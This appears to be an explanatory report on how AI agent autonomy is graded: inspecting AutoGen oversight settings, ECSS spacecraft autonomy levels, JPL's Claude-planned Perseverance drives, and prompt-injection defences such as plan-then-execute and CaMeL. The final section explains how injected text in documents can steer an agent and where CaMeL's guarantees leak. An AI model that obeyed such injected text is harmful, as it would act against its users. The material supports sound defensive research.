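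### Inspecting AutoGen applications

Cihon and colleagues include the user in their classification. They define autonomy as a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight, and they look for evidence of it in programs that developers built with AutoGen. AutoGen is an open-source framework from Microsoft that provides ready-made orchestration code, which developers adapt by changing its settings. Because many applications use the same settings, raters know where to look for this evidence.

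The inspection covers five attributes of an agent. Two describe its impact (its actions and its environment), and three describe the oversight over it. Each attribute has three grades, from lower to higher autonomy.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Prepared tools | Any code | `code_execution_config` |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Container that protects the host machine | Internet and host machine | `use_docker`, `browser_config` |
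| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, but with a limit | No limit | `max_rounds`, `max_consecutive_auto_reply` |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | `human_input_mode` |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | None; raters search for logging and display code |

The container in the second row is usually created with Docker, software that runs a program in an isolated space on a computer. An agent inside the container cannot directly alter the host machine, but it can reach the internet unless the developers block access.

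Some settings determine grades directly. An application gets the lower grade if `human_input_mode` is `ALWAYS`, the middle grade if it is `TERMINATE` or differs between agents, and the higher grade if it is `NEVER`. For actions, raters give the higher grade unless the developers have set `code_execution_config` to `False`, so they treat a missing setting as permission to run code.

In the pilot, three researchers graded ten applications: five popular programs that depend on AutoGen and five that the team chose as especially significant. They then settled on consensus grades. The table shows how many applications received each grade and how well the researchers agreed.

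| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance. Three raters form three pairs. If they grade an application "middle, middle, higher", one pair out of three agrees. Let *P* be the average share of agreeing pairs across all applications, and let *E* be the share expected by chance, which is the sum of the squared proportions of each grade. Then

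κ = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa across all five attributes was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. The scores for environment, observability and actions were each below their threshold for substantial agreement.

The kappa of 0.30 for actions probably understates how well the raters agreed, because the grades were unevenly spread: eight of the ten applications got the higher grade and two the middle one. If the raters' individual grades had the same spread, 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs would agree by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that about 78% agreed. The same calculation for orchestration, where the grades were more evenly spread, gives about 80%, so the raters may have agreed about equally often on both attributes. With only ten applications, one or two disagreements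 can also change kappa noticeably.

Actions were still hard to grade because AutoGen's settings do not list everything an application can do. Developers can write their own tools or add a second framework. For observability, the raters had to decide whether logs that help developers find bugs are also useful to users.

### What inspection can establish

Raters can tell from a program's code whether it requests human input, limits the number of rounds, or runs code directly on the host machine. They don't have to run the agent, so a dangerous one cannot do damage during the evaluation. Comparing many programs this way also takes less work than the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose. The pilot compared ten applications and found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's defaults, but Composio's developers consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a Docker container.

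Cihon and colleagues list several things that can't be learned from the code, including behaviour that emerges only in complex surroundings, how the agent adjusts to its user, and effects of its actions that later change its behaviour. They also leave out how specific the agent's goals are and what it does when something fails, because these depend on the model or on how people deploy the agent.

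Even a setting for human input can be ambiguous. An AutoGen agent set to `ALWAYS` may carry on after a delay if the developers gave it an automatic reply, like the consultant version of the library-upgrade agent. A system can also have one agent that talks to the user and runs many sub-agents that never do. The grades also do not show how much each consultation covers. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that asks for approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click, and leave the question open.

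The published grades illustrate the difficulty. Cihon and colleagues say that Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama each have one sub-agent that involves a person, while the others work alone. Under their rule for mixed settings, both applications should be in the middle, but the consensus put Dream Team in the higher grade and GraphRag_Ollama in the lower one. The raters may have considered whether the person was the main source of input or only a fallback. That distinction is sensible, but it requires judgement because the setting does not record it.

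Inspection also requires access to the code, and most of the products in the AI Agent Index are entirely closed-source.

### The library-upgrade agent under both methods

To compare the methods, suppose that the library-upgrade agent chooses from prepared tools, such as a file editor and a test runner. Its developers build all six versions with the AutoGen release that the raters inspected. They limit the number of rounds in the single-loop and planner–executor designs, but not the number of repair agents that the orchestrator's lead model can create.

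| Version | Hugging Face, launch | Hugging Face, current | Mitchell and colleagues | Cihon: orchestration | Cihon: human in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop, approval | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | Middle | Middle |
| Single loop, observer | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | Middle | Higher |
| Planner–executor, approval | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | Middle | Middle |
| Planner–executor, observer | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | Middle | Higher |
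| Orchestrator, approval | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | Higher | Middle |
| Orchestrator, observer | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | Higher | Higher |

The user setting does not change any of the star ratings. Only the current version of the scale distinguishes between any of the designs, and it does so because the orchestrator's lead model starts other agents.

The planner–executor design deserves two stars if the program always passes the planner's list to the executor, because the model then does not decide whether to start another agent. If the planner's reply determines whether the executor runs, the design arguably deserves three. If the single-loop agent wrote its own commands instead of choosing prepared tools, it would be a code agent with three stars, the same rating the current version gives the orchestrator.

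The inspection records the two differences in separate columns. The orchestration grade reflects the third design's lack of a limit, and the human-in-the-loop grade reflects the user setting. If all six versions ran in the same container and kept the same logs, their other three grades would be the same. Cihon and colleagues do not combine the five grades into a single level, which is probably wise because an average would let good logging make up for a missing approval step.

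The middle grade for the approval versions is a judgement, because AutoGen's `human_input_mode` has no value that means "ask before installing and submitting". The developers would probably write the submission tool so that it asks the user, and set `human_input_mode` to `NEVER`. A rater who read the tool's code would find the approval step, but an automatic search for the setting would report that the agent never consults anyone.

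### What happened to AutoGen's settings

In January 2025, Microsoft released version 0.4 of AutoGen with a new architecture (Microsoft, 2025). The company's *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4* describes this version as a rewrite from the ground up. Later that year, VentureBeat reported that AutoGen would get bug fixes and security patches but no new features, and that Microsoft was directing customers to a successor called Agent Framework. Agent Framework reached the release-candidate stage in February 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), and version 1.0 followed on 3 April, according to Ayswarrya G's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). Microsoft's project page, *AutoGen*, now describes the software as managed by its community.

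The table traces three of the inspected attributes through these changes, using Microsoft's guide to version 0.4 and its guide to Agent Framework.

| Attribute | AutoGen 0.2 | AutoGen 0.4 | Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | `code_execution_config` on an agent | A separate `CodeExecutorAgent` in the team | A code interpreter among the agent's tools |
| Consulting a person | `human_input_mode` on an agent | A `UserProxyAgent` in the team | A request that pauses the workflow |
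| Limiting the interaction | `max_consecutive_auto_reply`, `max_round` | `max_turns` or a termination condition | Depends on the pattern; `max_round_count` in one of them |

The old rules find nothing in the newer programs and can give the opposite of the right answer. For version 0.2, the raters treated a missing `code_execution_config` as permission to run code. A chatbot built with version 0.4 also lacks that line, but it can't run code unless someone has added a `CodeExecutorAgent` or another tool that runs code. The old rules would give the chatbot the highest grade for actions even without such a tool.

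The effect of setting no limit has also changed. For orchestration, Cihon and colleagues gave the highest grade when the developers had set no maximum. In AutoGen 0.4, an assistant agent stops after one round of tool calls if its developers do not set `max_tool_iterations`. An agent in the successor framework keeps calling tools until it has a final answer, although Microsoft adds built-in protection against endless loops. Smolagents has a default maximum of 20 steps, according to Hugging Face. When the code sets no limit, a rater therefore needs to know the framework, and often its version, to tell what the agent will do.

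The number of agents can change for reasons that don't concern the user. In AutoGen 0.2, a chatbot that looked up the weather needed two agents, one to request the tool and another to execute it. Microsoft explains that in version 0.4, one agent does both. A classification that counted agents would treat these as different designs, even though a person asking about the weather would notice no difference.

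Agent Framework makes some kinds of oversight easier to build. Microsoft says AutoGen's teams ran continuously once started and had no built-in way to pause for a person, whereas any step in the new workflows can pause for approval. One orchestration pattern lets the user review the plan before work begins. Developers also lay out each workflow as an explicit graph, which should help an inspector follow the order of events.

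Other features make inspection harder. A developer can give an agent extra tools each time the program calls it, so the agent's definition does not list everything it can do. Developers can also insert functions, called middleware, that run before each tool call and can block it. In Microsoft's example, one stops any call whose inputs contain the word "password". Such a function could be the program's most important safeguard, and it could have any name.

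The old settings still exist in AG2, a fork that continues the older line of AutoGen and keeps the same interfaces, according to the third-party *AutoGen to AG2 Migration Guide*. Microsoft also lost control of the original `pyautogen` package, and others have published its releases since version 0.2.34. Two programs whose developers both say they use AutoGen may therefore need different inspection rules.

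### Control moves from the code to the model

An auditor can keep up with renamed settings by reading migration guides, but will have a harder time when developers move a decision from the code to the model.

One such decision is how to divide up a task. In Anthropic's Research feature, the developers' code makes it possible to start subagents, but the model decides what each one should look for. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described this approach as less suited to most coding tasks, partly because language models were not yet good at delegating to one another in real time. By 2026, Anthropic's coding agent had a coordinator mode that delegated tasks this way.

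The model can also take over the order of tool calls. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes how Claude can write code that contains several tool calls and the logic connecting them, instead of using the ordinary loop. Only the output of this code returns to the model. Letting the Opus 4.6 model filter its own tool results in this way raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Anthropic says the decision about orchestration "moves from the harness to the model". The model writes the if/else switches and loops that Hugging Face's scale depends on while it works, so an inspector will not find them in the developers' files.

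Better models can make whole components of an agent system unnecessary. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that Anthropic used to build complete applications. In a passage quoted in *The Latticework* (2026), Rajasekaran argues that each component reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions can quickly become outdated. An earlier version divided projects into short stages called sprints. Anthropic dropped the sprints with Opus 4.6 because the model could keep its work coherent without them, according to the blog post *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*.

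Anyone who took a more elaborate program as a sign of more autonomy would misread this change, because the new program has fewer parts but leaves more decisions to the model.

Some laboratories also train the model to direct other agents. The Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train the orchestrator in its Kimi K2.5 model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 coordinated steps. The training includes a measure called "Critical-Steps", which penalises the orchestrator for starting agents that do not speed up the work. The survey found no other company that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way. In such a system, the rule for when to start another agent is in the model's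 numerical weights, so nobody can read it like a line of code.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, defines an agent swarm as having a set of subagents that "is not fixed before execution". At each step, the orchestrator chooses an action based on the current state of the task. It can choose to create a subagent, whose configuration it then specifies. Subagents can have different roles, tools and underlying models. A static inspection could find the function that creates subagents but could not list the agents the orchestrator will create for a particular task.

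#### Ratings that no longer separate agents

The lower levels of Hugging Face's scale still separate a text summariser from a router. The upper levels mostly don't distinguish between current coding agents, which choose tools, decide when to stop and often write and run code. Mini-SWE-agent gets three stars because it runs commands that the model writes, and Kimi K2.5 with 100 subagents gets three stars too. A product that can start subagents also gets three stars, even if its user never needs one.

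The actions attribute did little to distinguish the applications in the pilot, where eight of the ten had the higher grade. It will be even less useful for distinguishing coding agents, since nearly all of them need to run code.

A different problem with the limit on rounds is that the grade for orchestration doesn't reflect how many steps the limit allows. Suppose the lead model in the orchestrator version may take at most 20 turns, start five repair agents in each turn and give each of them 20 steps. The repair agents could take 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 steps in total, but this version would get the same middle grade as the single-loop version with a limit of 20 steps. An agent limited to a million rounds would also get the middle grade, although it would be unlimited in practice.

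Environment and human oversight are easier to read from the code, provided that the orchestration code enforces them. A container restricts every subagent inside it, whatever instructions the lead model writes for them. If the program blocks every submission until the user approves it, an auditor can identify that oversight without knowing how many agents prepared the change. But if the lead model chooses each subagent's permissions, the auditor cannot read those permissions from the code in advance.

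### Rewriting the flags for each framework

Defenders of code inspection can reply that Cihon and colleagues chose the settings as evidence for five attributes, not as the definition of autonomy. The attributes still make sense, because an inspector can ask whether any agent consults a person or what it can alter, whichever framework its developers used. When Microsoft replaces `human_input_mode` with a request that pauses the workflow, someone can write a new rule that detects the request. Cihon and colleagues call their study a pilot and propose extending it to other frameworks and using AI to help with the grading.

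The reply is right about the attributes, and this makes the inspection more robust than a scale defined by components. AI graders could also read a whole program instead of searching for a few names, so they might find an approval step hidden in a custom tool. They would still need information about each framework's default behavior, and they could not read decisions the model hasn't made yet.

The rules would need continuing maintenance. Someone would have to write one set for AutoGen 0.2 and AG2 and separate sets for AutoGen 0.4, Agent Framework and smolagents, then revise a set whenever its framework's defaults changed. Agents with their own orchestration code, such as Claude Code, would also need their own rules. Each new set would have to be tested for agreement between raters, because the kappa of 0.64 comes from three people applying one set of rules to ten programs.

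Comparisons between frameworks would need a further check. If an application moved from AutoGen to Agent Framework and its grade for human oversight rose, the developers might have removed an approval step, or the rule for Agent Framework might not have detected a step that was still there. To tell which, an auditor could build the same small agent in both frameworks, with the same approval step, and check whether both sets of rules gave it the same grade.

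## Spacecraft levels that follow the planning and execution layers

The rules for inspecting AutoGen programs stopped working when Microsoft rewrote the framework. European space engineers have a scale that also seems to follow the structure of software, but it has lasted much longer. Its four levels, E1 to E4, range from direct control by people on Earth to a spacecraft that plans its own work. They are part of the standard ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, whose current edition is *Space segment operability* (2025). ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations.

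### The four levels

ECSS defines on-board autonomy as a spacecraft's capability to manage routine or contingency operations "without ground segment intervention for a given period of time". The ground segment is everything that operates the spacecraft from Earth, including stations, software and staff. The table's descriptions and functions follow ECSS, but its last column is an interpretation.

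| Level | How the spacecraft carries out its mission | Functions it needs | Typical software |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Mainly under real-time control from the ground | Receiving commands; storing a few for safety | Command handler |
| E2 | By following operations that the ground planned in advance | Storing commands for later release | Scheduler |
| E3 | By adapting its operations | Responding to events; running control procedures | Executive, which runs procedures and checks their progress |
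| E4 | By pursuing goals | Re-planning the mission around its goals | Planner |

Suppose a spacecraft has to photograph an asteroid. At E1, an operator sends each command as it is needed. At E2, the operator uploads a list of commands in advance, with times for the turn and the picture. At E3, a stored procedure might start the camera when the asteroid comes into view and skip the picture if the battery is low. At E4, the operator asks for pictures of the asteroid this week, and the spacecraft works out when to turn and when to take them.

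The levels differ in how much detail the ground has to settle beforehand, not in how long a spacecraft can work alone. An E2 spacecraft with a long enough command list could go without contact for as long as an E4 spacecraft. ECSS sets that duration separately, as a number of days that each mission chooses. For deep-space missions it is typically ten days plus the longest period when the Sun interrupts communication.

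ECSS grades data storage separately, as D1 (essential data only) or D2 (all mission data). The previous edition (ECSS, 2008) also had two levels for fault management. An F1 spacecraft put itself into a safe state after a failure, and an F2 spacecraft also resumed normal operations. The 2025 edition drops the F levels but keeps detailed requirements for fault management.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

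NASA tested software for all of this work in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent controlled parts of the Deep Space 1 probe. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three main components: a planner, an executive and a diagnosis system named Livingstone. They worked together roughly as follows:

1. Operators stored goals on the spacecraft, such as spending an hour each day determining its orbit.
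2. The planner worked out that this required pictures of asteroids. It asked the navigation software which asteroids to use, then scheduled the pictures and the turns that would point the camera at them. Producing a plan took 50 to 90 minutes.
3. The executive broke each task into commands, sent them, and checked that conditions such as "camera on" continued to hold.
4. Livingstone compared the sensor readings with what the commands should have produced. If they did not match, it inferred the likeliest fault and recommended a repair.
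5. If no repair worked, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan.

The executive provides the functions ECSS lists under E3, and the planner provides those under E4. Livingstone has no E level of its own because ECSS treats fault management separately, so the layers and levels do not match one to one, even in a system this clearly layered.

Operators could also use Remote Agent with only some of its components. Bernard and colleagues list six autonomy levels for it. The ECSS levels in this table are an interpretation.

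| Remote Agent level | Ground | Planner | Executive | Nearest ECSS level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends real-time commands | Not used | Not used | E1 |
| 2 | Prepares a command sequence | Not used | Runs the sequence | E2 |
| 3 | Prepares a plan | Not used | Runs the plan | E3 |
| 4 | Prepares a plan and submits it as goals | Confirms the plan | Runs the plan | E3 or E4 |
| 5 | Prepares part of a plan | Completes the plan | Runs the plan | E3 or E4 |
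| 6 | Sets goals | Prepares the plan | Runs the plan | E4 |

The same architecture supports all six levels. The team designed the experiment to start at Remote Agent's level 3, to build the project's confidence, and then move to level 6. An auditor who found the planner in the software would know that the spacecraft could operate at E4, but not whether it was doing so on a given day. ECSS defines autonomy as a capability, so Deep Space 1 would arguably count as E4 even while the planner was idle. J3016 avoids this ambiguity by assigning levels to features rather than to the whole vehicle.

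### Whether the levels are architectural

The main argument for calling the scale architectural is its list of functions. E2 requires the ability to store commands "in an on-board scheduler", and E3 requires on-board control procedures. Both sound like parts of a program, and a spacecraft engineer would recognise the stack of scheduler, executive and planner.

But ECSS defines these parts by what they do. An on-board schedule is any facility that stores and releases commands loaded in advance from the ground, however its developers built it. The entry for E4 lists only "Goal-oriented mission re-planning", without mentioning a planner. As with J3016's driving loops, a single neural network with no separate planner could satisfy that entry. The levels are therefore better understood as functional. They resemble the layers in spacecraft software because engineers commonly built one layer for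 each function.

The Perseverance rover on Mars shows how an auditor could go wrong by looking for a component. Until October 2023, the rover carried out its activities at times the ground team had fixed (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). This wasted time and energy because planners had to allow for slow drives and cold motors. On Curiosity, an older rover that worked the same way, activities took on average 28% less time than planners had allowed, according to a study cited in *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024).

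Perseverance now runs software called On Board Planner. Operators send it a set of activities with priorities, time windows and constraints, for example that the rover must finish a drive before it photographs its new surroundings. The software places the activities one at a time in order of priority and does not revisit earlier placements. If a drive ends early, the rover can start its next activity or go to sleep sooner. If the day departs too far from the schedule, the software makes a new one. Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026) reports that it does so about 16 times a day. The software has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026).

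E3, which covers adaptive operations, is probably the better level for the rover's On Board Planner, because people on Earth still choose the activities and the software mostly decides when to do them. Remote Agent's planner had more to decide, since it turned a request to determine the orbit into pictures of particular asteroids. An auditor who only checked whether the rover had a planner might choose E4. E4 is also defensible because ECSS does not define how general an instruction must be to count as a goal.

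The scale's one structural condition is that the spacecraft must perform the function on board. This makes sense for missions where a signal takes many minutes to arrive. It also means a level can depend on where a program runs.

The definitions have been stable. The standard's first issue, ECSS (2005), already contained a table of execution levels. Between the 2008 and 2025 editions, the main change to E1 to E4 was that "time-tagged" and "time-based" commands became "deferred" commands, a term that also covers commands released when the spacecraft reaches a certain position. ECSS changed so much of the remaining text that it started a new database for the requirements. This is good evidence that the levels are robust, but they have also faced less pressure to change than J3016's. ECSS writes only that the levels "can be identified" and gives no procedure for assigning them, so an awkward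 case such as On Board Planner does not force a revision of the definitions.

### What each level lets an auditor inspect

Because each function usually has its own software, an auditor can work out what to ask for from the claimed level. At E2, the auditor needs the command list, which specifies what the spacecraft will do and when, so checking it comes close to checking the behaviour. At E3, the auditor needs the stored procedures and the events that trigger them. E3 allows more possible outcomes, but someone can follow each branch.

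At E4 the auditor would ask for the goals and the planner's model, which is its description of the spacecraft. In Remote Agent, engineers wrote this model in a special language and kept it separate from the program that searched for plans. Under one rule, firing the ion engine takes 2,416 watts, the spacecraft must point in a constant direction throughout, and the engine must be on standby immediately before and after. An engineer who knew the spacecraft but not the search program could check this rule.

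Rules like these limit the plans without listing them. Nobody could examine every plan Remote Agent might produce, so its developers tested samples. They ran 269 planner tests on ordinary computers for each release. On one of the most realistic test systems, which used flight computers, they could run only ten tests in four weeks.

The flight exposed a bug that this testing had not removed. It was in the executive, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), so even a perfect review of the planner's model would have missed it. The bug ended the first run after the team had met about 70% of its objectives. The team designed a six-hour scenario to cover the rest and flew it a little over two days later (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*). Across the experiment, Remote Agent responded correctly to all four simulated faults.

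Testers of Perseverance's planner faced a similar difficulty. Parjan and Gaines describe 32 groups of tests that covered 154 requirements, such as managing the battery and heating a motor before using it. They say the main challenges included the uncertainty that flexible timing introduces and the need to reduce an unlimited range of Martian conditions to a finite set of tests.

ECSS gives auditors some help at every level because it requires that ground operators be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually and read any parameter it uses. An auditor could therefore ask an operator to disable re-planning on a test system and see what the spacecraft can still do. ECSS gives the least help at the highest level, since it refers readers to detailed requirements for scheduling, control procedures and event-triggered actions, but to none for goal-oriented re-planning.

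### The AI-planned drives on Mars

In December 2025, JPL used Anthropic's model Claude to plan two of Perseverance's drives. Mars is too far away for people to control a rover in real time, so human planners normally study the terrain and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover then drives from one waypoint to the next. For these two drives, Claude chose the waypoints. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the distances as 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

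JPL introduced the route as one that AI created "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes more human involvement. The two accounts together give this sequence:

1. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed images taken from orbit, along with data on the slopes. It built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the drive commands in the rover's command language.
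3. The engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables.
4. The engineers reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, pictures from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the engineers divided the route there more precisely.
5. JPL sent the commands to Mars, and Perseverance carried them out.

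JPL's wording is accurate for Claude's draft of the route but not for the version that went to Mars.

The rover also made some decisions of its own. Its AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints, and JPL's animation of the second drive shows the path options the rover was evaluating. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that AutoNav had already evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year.

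| Work | Ordinary drive | December 2025 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing waypoints | Human planners on Earth | Claude on Earth, with minor changes by engineers |
| Checking the commands | Engineers, with a simulation | Engineers, with a simulation |
| Steering between waypoints | Rover | Rover |

Perseverance's driving gets the same ECSS level in both columns, whichever level one assigns, because the E levels cover only what happens on the spacecraft and the only work that was reassigned was on Earth. The rover received waypoints and followed them, as it had for years.

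This is the right answer for some purposes. An engineer who wants to know how the rover would cope with a week of lost contact doesn't need to know who chose last week's waypoints. But the level is a poor guide to how much of the mission's work people do. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve their route-planning time. "Without the ground" was a reasonable approximation of "without people" when people did nearly all the planning on Earth, but it becomes less accurate as models take over work in the control room.

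The opposite mismatch is also possible. If JPL installed the same model on the rover, and engineers still reviewed and edited every route before the rover moved, the on-board functions would look more like E4 even though people did as much as before. The user-role levels from Feng and colleagues fit both cases better. If Claude is the agent and the engineers are its users, the December drives were at about Level 2 because the engineers could edit the plan, and moving the model to Mars would not change the level.

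### A layer scale for software agents

The scale below adapts the spacecraft layers to software agents. It is invented for illustration.

| Level | Components in the system | What the user provides |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Executor | The steps |
| L2 | Planner and executor | A goal |
| L3 | Goal-setter, planner and executor | General instructions |

At L1, a user would write out every step of a library upgrade, and the system would carry them out. At L2, the user would name the library and the system would work out the steps. At L3, another component would watch for new releases and decide which libraries to upgrade. ECSS has no equivalent of L3, since the goals at E4 can come from the ground. Remote Agent had already blurred the boundary between L2 and L3, because its navigation software could add goals for the planner, such as when to fire the engine.

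The next table shows how an auditor could classify the six versions of the library-upgrade agent, either by looking for the named components or by asking who does the planning and who sets the goals.

| Version | Level by components | Level by work done |
|---|---|---|
| Single loop, approval | L1 or none | L2 |
| Single loop, observer | L1 or none | L2 |
| Planner–executor, approval | L2 | L2 |
| Planner–executor, observer | L2 | L2 |
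| Orchestrator, approval | L2 or L3 | L2 |
| Orchestrator, observer | L2 or L3 | L2 |

The planner–executor design is easy to classify because its developers built the two components in L2's definition. The single-loop design has no separate planner, because one model both chooses the repairs and makes them. An auditor who requires a separate planner has to choose L1, which implies that the user wrote the steps, or assign no level. The auditor could count the model as both planner and executor, but would then be classifying the agent by function.

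The orchestrator is hard to classify at the other end of the scale. L2 is the more sensible level for the whole system, because all the objectives that its lead model gives the repair agents serve the upgrade the user requested. But the lead model could be classed as a goal-setter because it writes those objectives. A rule that assigns L2 would again have to specify whose goal it is, as well as which component wrote it.

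A classification by components also fails when developers redesign the agent. If they replaced the planner and executor with a single loop, the level would fall from L2 to L1 or disappear, although the user still provided only a goal. If they instead kept both components but let users skip the planner and upload their own list of steps, as operators could with Remote Agent, the system would remain at L2 even when the user did the planning.

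Classifying by work done avoids these errors, but it puts all six versions at L2. Neither method distinguishes a user who must approve the submission from one who can only watch, because approving an action is neither planning it nor carrying it out. Without a separate rating for approval, the layer scale is not much use to someone deciding whether to leave the agent unsupervised.

The agent scale also lacks much of what makes the spacecraft levels useful to auditors. Remote Agent's planner worked from rules that an engineer could read, but the library-upgrade agent's planner is a language model, whose weights nobody can read that way. An auditor can read the list of steps from one upgrade but has no equivalent of the ion-engine rule to show what the next list may contain.

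The list itself is still useful. Developers could require the single-loop version to save its intended steps to a file before it changes anything, and to record any later departure from them. For any of the three designs, an auditor could then compare the file with the log of the agent's actions.

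## What an agent's architecture reveals about security and errors

Comparing a saved plan with a log can reveal an agent's departures from the plan, but only after they happen. Some architectures rule out certain departures before the agent starts. This is the strongest reason to record how developers built an agent, because two agents can give their users the same role but differ in what anyone can guarantee about them.

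The guarantees concern untrusted text, which is anything an agent reads that did not come from its user or developers, such as an email, a web page or a new library's documentation. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads in the same form, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone writes a sentence to cause this mistake. Training and filters make the mistake rarer but cannot rule it out, because they still depend on a model's judgement. In a single loop, the model that reads the text also chooses the next action, so guaranteeing safe actions would require guaranteeing that the model never makes this mistake.

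### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that follow it to some degree. One is the plan-then-execute pattern, which they illustrate with an assistant that can use a calendar and an email account:

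1. The user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss.
2. Before opening the calendar, the model writes a plan with two tool calls. One reads today's entries and the other sends an email to the boss's address.
3. The assistant makes those two calls in that order and fills in the body of the email from the calendar.

Calendar entries cannot add a third call or change the recipient, because the model chose the calls and the recipient before reading any entries. An entry can still change what the email says. The pattern also doesn't protect against instructions inside the user's own request, such as those in a passage pasted from a website.

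An agent with a planner and an executor does not automatically have this property. If the planner revises its plan after reading the executors' reports, as in Weber's definition, untrusted text in a report can influence the new plan. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), the executor can be a small language model, a reason-and-act agent or ordinary code. A reason-and-act executor chooses its own actions within each step, so the plan restricts it only if the orchestration code limits the tools it can use. An auditor who finds both components still has to check what text reaches the planner and what keeps the executor to the plan.

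### How CaMeL enforces a plan

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Its plan is a computer program, so it can include conditions and loops as well as a list of steps. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main parts:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the untrusted text.
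- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
- Security policies are short Python functions. Before a tool call, the interpreter gives them the call, its inputs and their tags, and they allow or deny it.

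Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model writes a three-line program. The first line fetches the messages, which the interpreter tags as untrusted. The second line passes them to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The interpreter stores the address in a variable and tags it as untrusted too. Before the third line sends the message, the interpreter checks whether a policy allows sending it to an address that came from untrusted text. The privileged model refers to the address only by its variable name, so it cannot read instructions that someone might have put there.

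#### The guarantee and its assumptions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the main guarantee: the tools an agent calls, and their order, stay within a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may decide which existing branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch. For example, if the program emails the boss only when the calendar contains a meeting, a calendar entry can determine whether the email goes out.

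This much holds even without security policies. The policies also limit the data that goes into each call, such as with a rule against sending private data to someone who has no right to read it. Someone has to write these rules for each set of tools, and the protection depends on how well they are written.

The guarantee also assumes that certain inputs can be trusted, which Nikolaou and colleagues list as the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools. If a developer wrongly marks a tool's output as trusted, the interpreter will treat text from that tool as safe.

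Another assumption is that the interpreter tracks every dependency between values, but Garby, Gordon and Sands show that it misses some. A variable can keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined its value. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), they describe a formal language for modelling designs like CaMeL and prove a noninterference theorem for it. The theorem limits how untrusted inputs can affect protected results in the formal model, so an auditor of a real product would still have to check the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and error handling make programs hard to analyse, and recommends a small language designed for security instead.

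None of this guarantees a correct result. The privileged model can write a bad program, and the quarantined model can extract the wrong address.

### Two approval versions of the library-upgrade agent

The approval version of the library-upgrade agent could use either a single loop or a fixed program like CaMeL's. In both designs, the orchestration code blocks installation and submission until the user approves, so both are Level 4 on the user-role scale from Feng and colleagues.

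In the single loop, the approval checks protect only those two actions. Between them, text from the library, such as documentation and error messages, can influence which other tools the agent uses and how it uses them.

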